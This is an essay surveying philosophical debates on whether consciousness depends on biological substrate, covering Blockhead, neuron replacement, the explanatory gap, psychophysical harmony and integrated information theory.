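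A very detailed specification may also exclude other animals. If pain requires every detail of human brain chemistry, an octopus can't be in pain. Cao cites a reply by William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale, who point out that people tend to describe minds loosely and brains in detail. Human and octopus brains would have a lot in common if we described them as loosely as we use the word "pain", and the two animals' pains would probably differ if we described them in as much detail as we describe brains.

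### Metabolism and electrical rhythms

Peter Godfrey-Smith thinks the details that matter most are those of living activity. His *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* starts from the scale at which cells work, millionths of a millimetre, where water molecules hit every larger molecule trillions of times a second. The working parts of a cell are too weak to overpower this motion, so they nudge vast numbers of random movements in useful directions.

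Even bacteria use this chemistry to sense things and keep themselves alive. *E. coli* compares the chemicals around it with those of a few seconds earlier. It keeps swimming straight if conditions are improving and tumbles at random if they are worsening. A digital camera also senses and computes, but it doesn't maintain itself or control its own boundaries.

In a brain, the processes that keep cells alive are mixed up with those that carry signals. A neuron that receives the same stimulus repeatedly responds a little differently each time, and Godfrey-Smith regards this sensitivity to history as raw material for learning. Engineers design computers so that use changes them only as their programs specify. In *Metazoa*, a 2020 book on the evolution of animal minds, he treated large-scale electrical dynamics as similarly important, including rhythms in which the activity of many cells rises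 and falls together. A computer could calculate how such a rhythm would develop without having that rhythm in its own electrical activity.

Godfrey-Smith accepts that a robot can really learn and perceive, in a coarse sense. But he thinks a living system and an ordinary computer can share only coarse functions, and that sharing these gives us no reason to expect the computer to have experiences like ours. He makes a good case that the two differ, but it is less clear that experience depends on the fine functions they don't share.

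Self-maintenance may not require living chemistry. *Life as Plasmas* (Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) discusses clouds of dust in electrically charged gas. The grains repel one another, but a steady flow of charged particles can bind them into helical strands, which channel the flow that holds them together. If the flow stops, the strands fall apart at once, whereas anyone can pause a computer simulation of them indefinitely. Hinrichs and colleagues don't claim the dust is alive, and in the laboratory it relies on an outside power supply. Still, if metabolism matters because it keeps an organism from falling apart, other materials might do something similar.

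In 2025, Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru proposed a related theory, biological computationalism, which they summarize in Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026). They hold that brains compute, but in a way that has three unusual properties:

- **Hybrid:** Discrete events, such as pulses, and continuous processes, such as changing voltages and chemical gradients, constantly affect each other.
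- **Scale-inseparable:** There is no clean boundary between the algorithm and the material that carries it out, so changing the material changes the computation.
- **Metabolically grounded:** A limited energy supply shapes what the brain can represent and how it learns.

Milinkovic and Aru don't restrict consciousness to living things. They think that if consciousness depends on this kind of computation, a machine might have it, but making ordinary digital programs larger may not be enough. It might take a new kind of hardware.

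According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025), Milinkovic and Aru have not fully established that these properties are part of what consciousness is. The properties might just be features of how living things happen to produce it. This objection is fair, because something can help produce an ability without being essential to it, as feathers help birds fly though bats fly without them. The objection also applies to Godfrey-Smith.

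### Block's different claim

In 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that LaMDA, one of the company's language models, was sentient. Ned Block responded that the only systems we are sure are sentient all process information mainly by converting electrical signals into chemical ones and back. He thought it foolish to assume this is unimportant.

Pelczar (2026), in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, explains that for Cao, biology is necessary only because it does things that nothing else can do. Block, by contrast, thinks biology contributes something that isn't functional. Cao and Godfrey-Smith doubt that anyone could build a silicon brain that performed every function of a human brain, down to the finest detail. If someone did, Block's arguments would give a reason to deny that it had a mind, but theirs would not. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* presents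 Block's recent view a little more cautiously, as the view that consciousness may depend on biological mechanisms below the level of computation.

Block is right about the systems we are sure of, but this doesn't show which of their features matters. Pelczar describes a magnet attached to a wooden dowel. Whenever the dowel turns, it spins the magnet, which produces an electrical field. It would be a mistake to infer that turning the dowel would still produce a field if the magnet were detached. Pelczar uses the example against people who think a brain's internal wiring is essential, but it applies equally to Block's view. In the animals we know, electrochemical signals, a certain kind of wiring and intelligent behaviour all occur together, and any of them might be like the dowel's turning, which accompanies the field but can't produce it alone.

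### One neuron at a time

David Chalmers uses an imaginary operation to argue that the material makes no difference to experience if the organization stays the same. Surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with silicon devices that do the same job, until no neurons are left. If the person has no experience at the end, it either vanished suddenly, when the surgeons replaced one particular neuron, or faded gradually. It would be odd for a single neuron to matter so much. But if experience faded, there would be a stage at which the person sincerely said that a tomato looked bright red when it hardly looked red. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that someone who was thinking normally could be so wrong, so he concludes that the silicon brain would have the same experiences as the original.

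In another version, the person has a silicon backup and a switch that transfers control between it and the natural brain. If the two produced different experiences, flipping the switch could make the colours the person sees change back and forth, and the person would not notice.

Godfrey-Smith replies that nobody could do the replacement as described. Silicon devices would differ from neurons in their timing, in how much their responses varied and in how they changed through use, so the person would behave more and more differently as the operation went on. He thinks these changes in behaviour would be signs that much had changed inside the person, and that the internal changes, rather than the behaviour itself, could affect experience.

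But a replacement may not need to match a neuron exactly. By Godfrey-Smith's own account, a neuron doesn't respond in the same way twice, yet people's minds persist from one day to the next. A silicon device might only need to stay within the range of variation that brains already tolerate. Cao's evidence suggests that even this would be very difficult. It doesn't refute Chalmers, though, because his claim is about what would follow if the organization were the same. Cao says her argument is compatible with that claim, and she doubts only that such different materials could have the same organization.

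Cochlear implants are a modest real example of replacing cells with a device, though the cells are in the ear and not the brain. Electrodes stimulate the auditory nerve directly, bypassing damaged sensory cells. Many users can follow a conversation in a quiet room but find that music sounds poor. The implant does the job of the lost cells if that job is only to make speech intelligible, but not if it includes conveying a melody well.

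### A brain made of spreadsheets

Pelczar thinks neither a brain's material nor its internal organization matters, as long as its outputs depend on its inputs in the right way. He arranges the main views from least to most demanding. They differ on two imaginary machines: a silicon copy of a brain with the same organization down to the level of neurons, and a machine that looks up every response in a table.

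| View | What a mind requires | Does the silicon copy have one? | Does the lookup machine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviourism | The right dispositions to behave | Yes | Yes |
| Input-output functionalism | The right dependence of a brain's outputs on its inputs | Yes | Yes |
| Mainstream functionalism | The right internal organization as well | Yes | No |
| Organicism (Block's view) | A living organism | No | No |

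The lookup machine is usually called Blockhead, because Block introduced it. In Pelczar's version, a computer running an Excel workbook controls a human body by radio. Each row of a spreadsheet lists a possible state of the senses, the response the muscles should make, and the sheet to open next. Here is a much simplified extract:

| Sheet | Senses | Muscles | Next sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | See a pan | Reach for the handle | 1 |
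| 1 | Feel a burn | Pull the hand away | 2 |
| 2 | See a pan | Fetch a cloth | 2 |

After a burn, Blockhead responds differently to the same pan. With only one sheet, it would always respond to the pan the same way and could never learn. The complete workbook would make the body do whatever it would have done with its original brain.

Nobody could build Blockhead. Even if its senses had only ten possible states and changed once a second, there would be 10⁸⁰ possible histories after 80 seconds, which is about the number of atoms in the observable universe. Pelczar accepts this and uses Blockhead only to distinguish between the theories. Cao thinks the impossibility matters more than Pelczar does. She thinks people are wrong to describe Blockhead as having the right functional organization, because nothing built that way could have it.

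Pelczar gives two arguments that thinking is a matter of inputs and outputs. The first starts from the ordinary view that beliefs and desires directly cause the behaviour we treat as evidence of them. The direct causes of that behaviour are the brain's input-output properties, so beliefs and desires must be properties of that kind. The second starts from the claims that natural selection favoured brains mainly for their cognitive abilities and that it favoured them mainly for making bodies behave in useful ways. A brain's wiring affects behaviour only by affecting how its outputs depend on its inputs, so cognitive abilities must be input-output properties too.

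The causal argument moves too quickly from what directly causes behaviour to what thinking is. A laptop that uses selection sort gives the same results as one that uses mergesort, but only its internal steps explain why it is slower on long lists. Pelczar could count the delay as part of a laptop's input-output profile, but the internal steps would still explain it. If reasoning is like sorting, the steps may be part of what reasoning is. Pelczar concedes that the evolutionary argument similarly leaves room for the view that cognition consists partly in how a brain does its main job. But he thinks nobody has given a good reason to think any particular internal feature is necessary.

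David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson suggest that Blockhead has no mind because almost everything about it is fixed in advance, and only the open sheet changes. Pelczar answers that which sheet is open depends on what has happened to the machine, much as a person's reactions depend on their past. He adds that he would still be able to think even if a demon had written down every possible state of his brain before he was born.

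Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avoid searches that grow exponentially, and Blockhead's search does grow that way. Pelczar replies that warm-blooded animals use more energy than cold-blooded ones to keep their bodies at a workable temperature, but both succeed. Blockhead might likewise think, but very wastefully. *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism* argues the opposite, on the grounds that all thinking and computing involve unavoidable trade-offs between energy and information. Pelczar seems right that waste alone doesn't disqualify a thinker. But where energy and time are limited, a sufficiently wasteful method can't work at all, so whether Blockhead could have a mind depends partly on whether we mean in this world or in any imaginable one.

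To extend his view to experience, Pelczar adapts Chalmers's switch. Blocky has an ordinary brain, except that a workbook performs the function of his visual cortex. Flipping the switch replaces the workbook with your natural visual cortex. The rest of Blocky's brain receives the same signals either way, and Pelczar argues that Blocky's beliefs therefore stay the same. If his visual experience disappeared or changed colour, he would still believe that it hadn't. Pelczar thinks this is impossible for someone sane and sober, so Blocky must see just as you do. He concludes that a complete Blockhead would also have ordinary human experiences.

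The argument is quite persuasive about Blocky, because most of his brain goes through the same states whichever way the switch is set, and this ordinary brain tissue can hold the belief that nothing has changed. It is less persuasive about Blockhead, who has only the workbook, because it works only for someone who already accepts that a workbook can have beliefs. Anyone unconvinced by the causal and evolutionary arguments can accept the conclusion about Blocky and reject it for Blockhead.

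### How closely two functions must match

Apart from Block, these philosophers mostly disagree about grain, or how detailed a description must be for two systems that fit it to count as doing the same thing. Pelczar needs only a description of how a brain's outputs depend on its inputs. Chalmers needs one that also includes the causal organization between them. Cao and Godfrey-Smith would include much of what happens inside and around each cell.

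Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, show how much can depend on this choice. They sort theories of consciousness into five levels of description, from behaviour to the whole organism in its environment, and build a model that combines a person's confidence in each level with evidence about a particular system. For current language models, it gave probabilities of consciousness from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on how they set that confidence and read the evidence. They present this range to show how sensitive the answer is to assumptions, not as an estimate.

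Experiments could help to settle which grain of description explains what brains do. According to *Is the mind a program*, a simulation can rely on a simplified description of a brain only if earlier states, as described, are enough to predict later ones. If the description covers only which neurons are firing, earlier firing must predict later firing without any information about chemistry. If adding data on nitric oxide, ATP and astrocytes never improved these predictions, Cao's details would seem much less important. If it consistently improved them, a description of firing alone would be too coarse.

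Even then, the missing details might add only small variations that cancel out across many cells. Mazviita Chirimuuta expects the patterns that matter to lie at a middle level, above individual cells. She compares them to the spiral of a tornado, which keeps its shape as the air moving through it changes. Harrison and colleagues adopt her view that living cells can be crucial to how a nervous system works even though other systems could perform the same functions. To test this, researchers would have to alter the chemistry, leave the larger pattern intact, and see whether the animal's behaviour changed.

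Researchers could also try to build replacements for parts of the brain. Neuromorphic chips contain physical circuits that work somewhat like neurons and synapses, whereas an ordinary computer only calculates what neurons would do. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* (Brinz 2026) uses such chips to examine the difference between simulating a brain and duplicating one. If a chip took over part of an animal's brain, and the animal went on learning and adapting normally for years, that would be evidence that much of the original chemistry wasn't needed for those functions. If the animal's behaviour gradually became abnormal, that would support Godfrey-Smith's view.

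No result of this kind would settle whether Block is right. If biology contributes something that isn't functional, a person could lose it without any change in what they do or say. Someone with a perfectly successful implant would report that tomatoes looked as red as before, and Block could still ask whether that was true.

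## Why a feeling suits the role it plays

People who touch a hot pan feel pain and pull their hand away, and pain seems to suit that response. Pulling away would make much less sense if the burn felt pleasant or produced an unrelated sensation, such as the smell of onions. Yet a physiologist's account of the nerves doesn't obviously explain why their activity hurts.

### Heat and C-fibres

Levine (1983), in *Materialism and Qualia*, compared two statements:

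- Heat is the motion of molecules.
- Pain is the firing of C-fibres.

Philosophers use C-fibres, a kind of nerve fibre, as a stand-in for whatever physical process underlies pain. Saul Kripke argued that if the statement "heat is the motion of molecules" is true, it could not have been false, and that the same holds for "pain is C-fibre firing". Yet both seem as if they could have been false. With heat, we can explain this impression away, because someone who tries to imagine heat without moving molecules is imagining something else that makes people feel warm. We can't do the same for pain, because anything that feels like pain is pain. Kripke concluded that pain isn't C-fibre firing.

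Levine thought this went too far, since a thing may be impossible even if we can imagine it. He drew a conclusion about explanation instead:

1. Our ordinary notion of heat is a notion of what heat does, such as making mercury expand and some gases rise.
2. Physics and chemistry explain how moving molecules do all this, which leaves nothing about heat unexplained.
3. C-fibre firing can explain what pain does in the same way. A pin excites nerve endings, these excite the C-fibres, and the C-fibres set off withdrawal.
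4. But our notion of pain also includes how it feels, and nothing about C-fibre firing seems to fit that feeling better than it would fit another.
5. So even if pain is C-fibre firing, saying so leaves a gap in our understanding that the statement about heat does not.

Heat has a feel too, but Levine says the feeling of warmth is, like pain, a sensation that physics leaves unexplained. He doesn't think functionalism closes the gap either, because even if pain is whatever state plays a certain role, we can still ask why a state with that role feels the way pain does. Ned Block imagined the whole population of China playing the role together, and it seems possible that the nation as a whole would feel nothing.

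There may be no explanation for why a feeling suits its role. Levine accepts that some facts have no explanation, such as the value of the gravitational constant, and that we understand falling bodies well enough without explaining that value. But feelings occur only in highly organized systems, and he finds it odd that inexplicable facts should occur there and not just in fundamental physics. He admits he has no theory of when it is reasonable to demand an explanation, so this part of his case rests largely on a sense of oddness.

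The gap also makes it hard to tell whether creatures unlike us feel pain. Suppose we meet aliens who act as if they are in pain but whose nervous systems are hydraulic, with "D-valves" that open when something injures them. Pain might be C-fibre firing alone, in which case the aliens don't feel it, or it might be either C-fibre firing or D-valve opening. If we knew which property of C-fibres explained why their firing hurts, we could check whether D-valves had it. Without that explanation, Levine can't see what evidence would show which view is right.

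### Why pain and not the smell of petrol

Farkas, in *Closing (or at Least Narrowing) the Explanatory Gap*, separates three questions that are easy to run together:

- Why does this brain process come with any feeling at all?
- Why does it come with pain and not, say, pleasure?
- Why does it come with exactly this pain and not a slightly stronger one?

Farkas thinks that the main question in Levine's paper is why C-fibre firing feels like pain and not pleasure, and that this question has an answer. In her view, Levine's mistake was to look for a direct fit between the feeling and the C-fibres. Other processes could have done the same job, and C-fibres could have done a different one, so a direct link was always likely to look arbitrary. She looks instead for a fit between the feeling and the job that C-fibres do.

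Pain is inherently unpleasant, so it makes sense that we try to stop it. We also feel it in a particular place, which directs us to the part of the body that may need attention, and worse injuries generally hurt more. Once we know which feeling suits the role, we can find out which physical process plays that role in humans. If that process is C-fibre firing, it goes with pain because it plays the role that pain suits.

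The smell of petrol would do pain's job badly. It has no felt location in the body, so we couldn't tell from it whether we had hurt a knee or a hand. If each body part had its own smell, we would still have to pick two smells out of a mixture after a fall that hurt both. Pleasure would do no better. Someone who believes all pleasure is sinful might find it distressing and avoid it, but we understand that reaction only because we know what pleasure is normally like.

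Farkas calls the theory behind this "phenomenal functionalism". On this theory, at least some of what an experience does depends on how it feels. An ordinary functionalist instead explains the feeling by the role. Both views imply that feeling and role belong together, so we couldn't swap the feeling for just any other while keeping the role fixed.

Colours are a harder test, because red is not unpleasant or located in the knee. Suppose your friend has always had the experiences you call green where you have those you call red, and the reverse:

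| Object | Your experience | Your friend's experience |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato | Red | Green |
| Orange | Orange | Yellowish green |
| Lemon | Yellow | Yellow |
| Cucumber | Green | Red |

You both learned to call the tomato "red", and you would both say that the orange looks somewhere between the tomato and the lemon. Either quality seems to suit the role the experience plays.

Farkas replies that such cases are rare, and that even this one may fail. She cites C. L. Hardin, who argued in 1987 that the structure of our colour experience rules out a perfect swap. For example, if people could experience more shades between red and yellow than between green and yellow, your friend would have too few experiences to match all the shades of orange that you can both tell apart. This kind of reply might show that no other quality could take red's place in the pattern, but it doesn't make it clearer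 why red suits tomatoes, in the way that unpleasantness makes it clearer why pain suits its role. And if every shade looked slightly darker to your friend, the pattern might stay the same. Farkas isn't sure what to say about that case, and she accepts that her approach doesn't explain why there are any feelings at all.

### A fortunate match

Locke thought God had simply chosen which sensations to attach to which physical processes. Farkas remarks that God chose wisely in the case of pain. In *Psychophysical Harmony*, Brian Cutter and Dustin Crummett use much the same fit between feeling and role to argue that God exists.

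Cutter and Crummett begin by assuming dualism, the view that feelings are distinct from physical states and that laws of nature link the two. They also assume that physical causes are enough to explain everything the body does. An injury then puts the brain into a state that makes the person pull away, and a law links that state to pain. If the law had linked it to pleasure, the person would still have pulled away. If the laws had swapped pleasure and pain throughout, people would avoid delightful experiences, willingly inflict agony on their children, and say "this is awful" about experiences that were wonderful. Cutter and Crummett use the term "psychophysical harmony" for the actual match between what we feel and what we do and say.

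Evolution alone doesn't explain why a feeling suits its role, as Philip Goff points out in Scientific American's *Why the Mystery of Consciousness Is Deeper Than We Thought*. Natural selection favours feeling pain at an injury only if pain makes animals avoid injuries. If pleasure made them avoid injuries instead, selection would have favoured feeling pleasure at injuries, and the animals would have survived just as well.

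Saying that the brain causes both the feeling and the words does little to explain why they suit each other. Cutter and Crummett imagine a machine that hums whenever it prints "RISING" and crunches whenever it prints "HIGH". A common cause inside the machine would explain those pairings. But if it made a rising tone with "RISING" and a high note with "HIGH", we would also want to know why the sounds suited the words. Letting the sounds influence the printing wouldn't explain this either, because they could influence it in countless ways unrelated to meaning.

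They put the argument in terms of probability:

new odds of God's existence = old odds × P(harmony | God) / P(harmony | no God)

Suppose the odds that God exists are 1 to 10, or about 9%, before considering harmony. Suppose also that harmony is 50 times as likely if God exists, because God would value creatures whose feelings and actions make sense together. Taking harmony into account raises the odds to 5 to 1, or about 83%. Cutter and Crummett consider 50 very conservative. For simplicity, they treat a purposeless universe as the only alternative to God, but they say harmony might equally support other views on which the universe aims at something valuable.

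### Physicalist replies

Pautz (2020) says in *Consciousness and Coincidence* that there is a coincidence to explain only if feelings are distinct from physical states and give us reasons by their nature. An identity theorist can deny both claims. If pain is a neural state, and it is bad roughly because we want to be rid of it, then it's hardly a coincidence that we try to get rid of bad sensations. Physicalists who think physical states necessarily produce distinct feelings can't give this reply. Pautz thinks they face the same problem as dualists, because the necessary connections would still follow a suspiciously convenient pattern.

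Cutter and Crummett object that pain is bad regardless of what it causes. They imagine a disembodied mind with exactly the same experience as someone being tortured. It has no limbs to pull away, but its experience is surely just as bad. This objection is strong against defining badness by bodily behaviour, but weaker against an identity theorist, who will doubt that such a mind is possible.

Functionalists can say that pain just is a state that makes us avoid injury, so it could not have had the role of pleasure. Cutter and Crummett answer that functionalism in general implies only that pain is *some* functional state. We had no reason to expect in advance that this state would cause avoidance, so the harmony between a feeling and its role is as surprising for functionalists as for dualists. And if functionalism is true, not even God could have arranged this harmony, since what pain is identical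 to can't be changed. They conclude that harmony is evidence against functionalism too.

To see where the disagreement lies, suppose we are 90% sure of functionalism, whether or not God exists, and give the remaining 10% to dualism. Suppose also that, under dualism, harmony has a 1 in 1,000 chance if nobody arranges it and a 1 in 2 chance if God can arrange it.

| If functionalism is true, harmony is | P(harmony, given God) | P(harmony, given no God) | Ratio |
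|---|---|---|---|
| A matter of luck | 0.0509 | 0.001 | 51 |
| Guaranteed | 0.95 | 0.9001 | 1.06 |

Even people who are fairly confident of functionalism get strong evidence for God in the top row, but they get almost none in the bottom row. So the argument depends heavily on whether, for all we knew in advance, pain might have turned out to be a state that makes us seek injury.

Some physicalists say that the idea of a creature that acts exactly as we do but has pain and pleasure swapped makes no sense. They hold "type-A materialism", which David Chalmers describes in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness* as the view that once we know what functions a system performs, we know everything interesting about its mind. Cutter and Crummett assume that type-A materialism is false, as most physicalists now do.

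Less radical physicalists could borrow from Farkas and say that if unpleasantness makes avoidance intelligible, we did have some reason to expect pain to go with avoidance. Cutter and Crummett partly agree, since they find it hard to imagine pain that doesn't make the sufferer try to end it. But they can easily imagine the trying having the wrong physical effects, or a pain that puts out a candle on the other side of the world. This limits Farkas's answer, which does better at connecting pain to the desire for it to stop than at connecting that desire to the movement of an arm. Still, it would be strange to say that a state was trying to get away from a fire if it regularly moved people closer to it.

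### Harmony without God

Several philosophers accept that harmony needs explaining but don't appeal to God. Goff proposes laws of nature that work towards goals, one of which is to make feelings and behaviour fit each other. Cutter and Crummett don't try to refute this rival to theism, because it also gives the universe a purpose.

Saad (2022) argues in *Harmony in a panpsychist world* that harmony supports panpsychism, roughly the view that conscious subjects exist throughout nature. A monkey typing a sonnet is less surprising if monkeys have typed a vast number of pages. Similarly, if most physical things have experiences that don't suit what they do, it is less surprising that a few, such as animals, have experiences that do. This explanation removes some of the surprise but requires an enormous number of mismatched minds. Saad does not conclude that panpsychism is true or that it is false.

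*Consciousness, psychophysical harmony, and anthropic reasoning* (Gómez-Torrente 2023) defends dualism by supposing that all possible worlds exist, or at least a great variety of them. Someone whose experiences seemed to be random static could not take science or philosophy seriously, so anyone in a position to wonder about harmony will find that their world appears harmonious. Cutter and Crummett argue against multiverse explanations in general that people with accurate vision but swapped pain and pleasure could still be observers, so harmony goes well beyond what observers need. That seems right about pain, though Gómez-Torrente is trying to explain only why harmony *appears* to hold.

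The same question arises about God. Cutter and Crummett quote Pautz, who asks why we shouldn't infer a God who loves cheese, given how much of it there is, or one who loves suffering. They reply that an all-knowing God would know there is reason to create valuable things, whereas a special fondness for cheese would be arbitrary. They accept that suffering may count against God's existence, but think harmony could outweigh it. Someone who finds God's existence extremely improbable to begin with can accept everything else in the argument and still reject its conclusion.

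### The overtones of a guitar string

If a feeling were nothing more than a physical structure, the match between the two would not be a matter of luck. Loorits (2014), in *Structural qualia*, defends this view of qualia, the qualities that make up what an experience is like. He starts from three claims that can't all be true: science describes only structure and relations, consciousness is something more than these, and science can explain consciousness. Loorits rejects the second claim, whereas Chalmers keeps it and denies that science as we know it can explain consciousness.

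Loorits relies on a hypothesis by Francis Crick and Christof Koch. When you see red, a group of perhaps 100 to 1,000 neurons becomes active enough to make you conscious of the color. This slightly raises the activity of many connected groups, which stand for things you or your ancestors have associated with red. No single association becomes conscious, but together they affect the parts of the brain that plan what you do. Loorits identifies the redness with this whole network of associations, which seems simple to you because you can't pick out its parts.

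Loorits takes his best example from Daniel Dennett. A low note on a guitar sounds like one simple thing until you have listened separately to its overtones, the higher notes that sound along with it. You can then hear the overtones in the original note and understand why it has its guitar-like quality. Loorits predicts that a future device could do the same for red by making some of red's associations conscious. A quality that could not be broken down this way would count against his theory.

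The theory also suggests why pain suits its role, since associations with injury and escape could be part of what pain is like. But each overtone in the example has its own sound, so the example doesn't show that a quality can be made of parts that have none. Loorits replies that the associations in the brain have no quality until they become conscious. Someone who agrees with Chalmers will say that this change is what needs explaining. Loorits concedes that the evidence doesn't rule out rejecting his view, and that nobody could directly experience the full structure of red.

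### Content from the inside

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, also identifies experience with a structure, but one made of causes and effects. Its supporters start from features of experience they consider self-evident, such as that each experience is unified and specific. They then work out what a physical system must be like to have those features. Its parts must affect one another so that the whole has effects on itself beyond those the parts have separately. A camera sensor with a million elements fails this test if each element responds only to its own light, because cutting the sensor in half would change nothing in either half.

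In integrated information theory, Φ measures how much integrated information a system has, and so how conscious it is. What the system is conscious of depends on its cause-effect structure, the pattern in how its parts, in their current state, constrain one another's possible states. Seeing red and smelling coffee are different patterns of this kind. In *Consciousness and Content from the Perspective of the Integrated Information Theory*, Negro (2023) argues that this amounts to a theory of content in which consciousness explains content, rather than the reverse.

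On this theory, the content of an experience depends only on what is inside the conscious system. If someone cut the system's connections to the senses and muscles but left its internal structure alone, the experience would stay the same. Silent neurons can contribute to the content, because it depends on what neurons could do as well as what they are doing. Evolution and learning tend to make the brain's structure match the structure of its surroundings, but the match doesn't give the experience its content. Swampman's experiences would therefore have all the contents of Davidson's from his first moment, which is hard to reconcile with Shea's and Millikan's theories.

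The theory has more trouble explaining content that can be true or false. Negro says that a cause-effect structure doesn't represent things in the outside world, and at best refers to them indirectly. That leaves it unclear why seeing an edge that isn't there would be a mistake.

Unconscious perception is another difficulty. In a 2008 experiment by Richard Henson and colleagues, people judged more quickly whether a face was famous if the same face had just appeared too briefly for them to notice it. This suggests that an unconscious state was about the face. Negro replies that the face-sensitive cells may have been outside the conscious system at that moment, so their activity was about a face only from an outside observer's point of view. The reply is consistent, but it means that much of what neuroscientists call representation has no content of its own.

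Negro argues only that integrated information theory would support this view of content if the theory were true. Its supporters assume that experience is identical to integrated information rather than deriving this from physics. Someone who shares Levine's worry can accept that the structures for red and green differ and still ask why the one for red looks red. The theory also doesn't explain why the structures that hurt are the ones that make us pull away, since a system could have the structure for pain without acting at all.

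## Whether the missing explanation is ordinary ignorance

We may be unable to explain why C-fibre firing hurts only because neuroscience is unfinished, just as research on why flies avoid zebra stripes is unfinished. Our ignorance about pain would be different in kind if someone could know every physical fact about the brain, reason about those facts perfectly, and still not know why its activity hurts. No one is in that position, so philosophers have had to imagine it.

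### The archangel and the smell of ammonia

Broad (1925), in *Mechanism & Its Alternatives*, imagined a "mathematical archangel" who can do any calculation and see the structure of atoms directly. Suppose all atoms consist of charged particles that obey the same laws in every combination. The archangel could then work out, without ever having come across ammonia, that it contains three hydrogen atoms for each nitrogen atom and dissolves readily in water. He could also predict what the gas would do to the lining of the nose and the nerves behind it. But Broad thought the archangel could not predict that ammonia would smell of anything, let alone what it would smell like, unless someone told him or he had smelled it himself.

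Broad supported this by comparing colours with movements. We can describe a movement that nobody has ever seen by giving its speed and direction. But if we had never seen sky blue, thinking about colour in general would not give us the idea of it, so we couldn't deduce that a certain vibration goes with that shade. This may be slightly too strong, since David Hume suggested that someone who had seen all the neighbouring shades might be able to imagine the missing one. Broad's argument is more convincing for someone who has never seen any colours or smelled anything.

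Some philosophers hope to avoid the problem by treating colours as properties of objects rather than minds, as Sarıhan (2023) discusses in *Deflating the Hard Problem of Consciousness by Multiplying Explanatory Gaps*. If we treat smells the same way, the smell belongs to the ammonia. But we will still want to know why a molecule with that structure has that smell, and the archangel seems no better able to deduce this.

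Broad applied the same test to chemistry and to life, where he was less sure of the result. A person who had never seen a clock could predict its behavior from the general laws of springs and wheels. In 1925, however, nobody could predict the properties of silver chloride from those of silver and chlorine, even by also studying their other compounds. Broad concluded that, as far as anyone knew, the law connecting silver chloride with its elements was "unique and ultimate", and that chemists could discover it only by studying silver chloride.

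Broad thought living things might be similar. On the view he called emergent vitalism, the chemicals in a living body and their arrangement completely determine what it does, but nobody could predict its behavior by studying those chemicals anywhere else. Unlike older forms of vitalism, this view doesn't add a vital force or other special ingredient. His example of a feature that might be unpredictable in this way was the power to reproduce.

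Scientists have since explained much of what Broad thought might be underivable. In 1927 Walter Heitler and Fritz London used the new quantum mechanics to explain why two hydrogen atoms bind together. Chemists now calculate many properties of molecules from physical laws, although they need approximations for all but the simplest molecules. In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick proposed that DNA copies itself by separating into two strands, each serving as a template for a new partner. Reproduction involves much more than copying DNA, but biologists no longer have much reason to expect it to need a law of its own.

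These cases show that our failure to derive something is poor evidence that nobody could. But Broad's argument about smell differed from his argument about silver chloride. He thought the laws of chemistry might be underivable because nobody had found a general law from which to derive them. For ammonia's smell, he assumed for the sake of argument that such laws existed, and claimed that the smell still would not follow from them. Chalmers makes a similar distinction about life. The vitalists wondered how matter could grow, heal and reproduce, and a mechanism that does these things answers their question. Chalmers thinks feeling is not just something that a body does. The history of chemistry and biology should make us less confident about this, but it doesn't show that he is wrong.

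### From atoms to water

The comparison with smell assumes that the archangel could work out everyday facts about things like water. Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, argue that a perfect reasoner who had the concept of water could do so, given four kinds of information:

- **P:** all the facts and laws of fundamental physics;
- **Q:** all the facts about what conscious beings experience;
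- **T:** the statement that the world contains nothing beyond what P and Q require, such as angels;
- **I:** a "you are here" marker, which tells the reasoner who they are and what time it is.

The reasoner would first use P to work out the shape, movement and composition of larger objects, a step that Chalmers and Jackson regard as only a change of scale. Q would help show how those objects look and feel to people. The reasoner would then recognize, without further observation, that the clear, drinkable liquid in the rivers, which consists of H₂O, is water.

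Chalmers and Jackson don't think this requires a definition of water. Suppose Smith has good reason to believe that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones has no Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's conclusion is true and he has good reasons for it, but most people can tell from the description alone that he doesn't *know* it, even though philosophers have failed for decades to agree on a definition of knowledge.

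Q is on the list because we rely partly on how things look and feel when we call something "water" or "hot". If physics doesn't settle the facts about experience, then scientists have explained water except for whatever in our concept of it depends on experience. Chalmers and Jackson say that their argument about water can't be extended to show that P, T and I imply Q, because facts about structure and movement don't obviously tell us what an experience is like. They leave open in the paper whether another argument could show it, though Chalmers has argued elsewhere that none could.

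In *Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap* (1999), Block and Stalnaker deny that scientific reductions depend on derivations like this. If they are right, our inability to derive pain from physics doesn't distinguish pain from water. As Polger points out, Chalmers would then lose one of his key arguments against physicalism, because nobody doubts that water is physical.

Block and Stalnaker imagine a woman who doesn't know that water consists of molecules. Given a complete theory of physics and a description of H₂O boiling, she can't deduce that water is boiling, because for all she knows she lives on Twin Earth. Chalmers and Jackson reply that this is why she also needs I, the information about her own place in the world. Block and Stalnaker also imagine "ghost heat", a nonphysical substance that makes things hot in the same way moving molecules do. They say that physics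 doesn't rule it out, and that we reject it because a world without it is simpler. Chalmers and Jackson reply that it is ruled out by T, the claim that the world contains nothing beyond what the rest of the description requires. Block and Stalnaker point out that T isn't part of physics, but the argument doesn't need it to be.

These are good replies, but Block and Stalnaker have a more general objection that is harder to answer. They say that when we decide what would count as water without investigating the world, we rely on theories and methods absorbed from science, such as a preference for simplicity, so the decision isn't pure reasoning. Chalmers and Jackson answer that experience may have given us the concept without justifying our use of it. For example, we can say what would count as water in a world that wasn't simple, so our belief that this world is simple can't be what justifies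 our answer.

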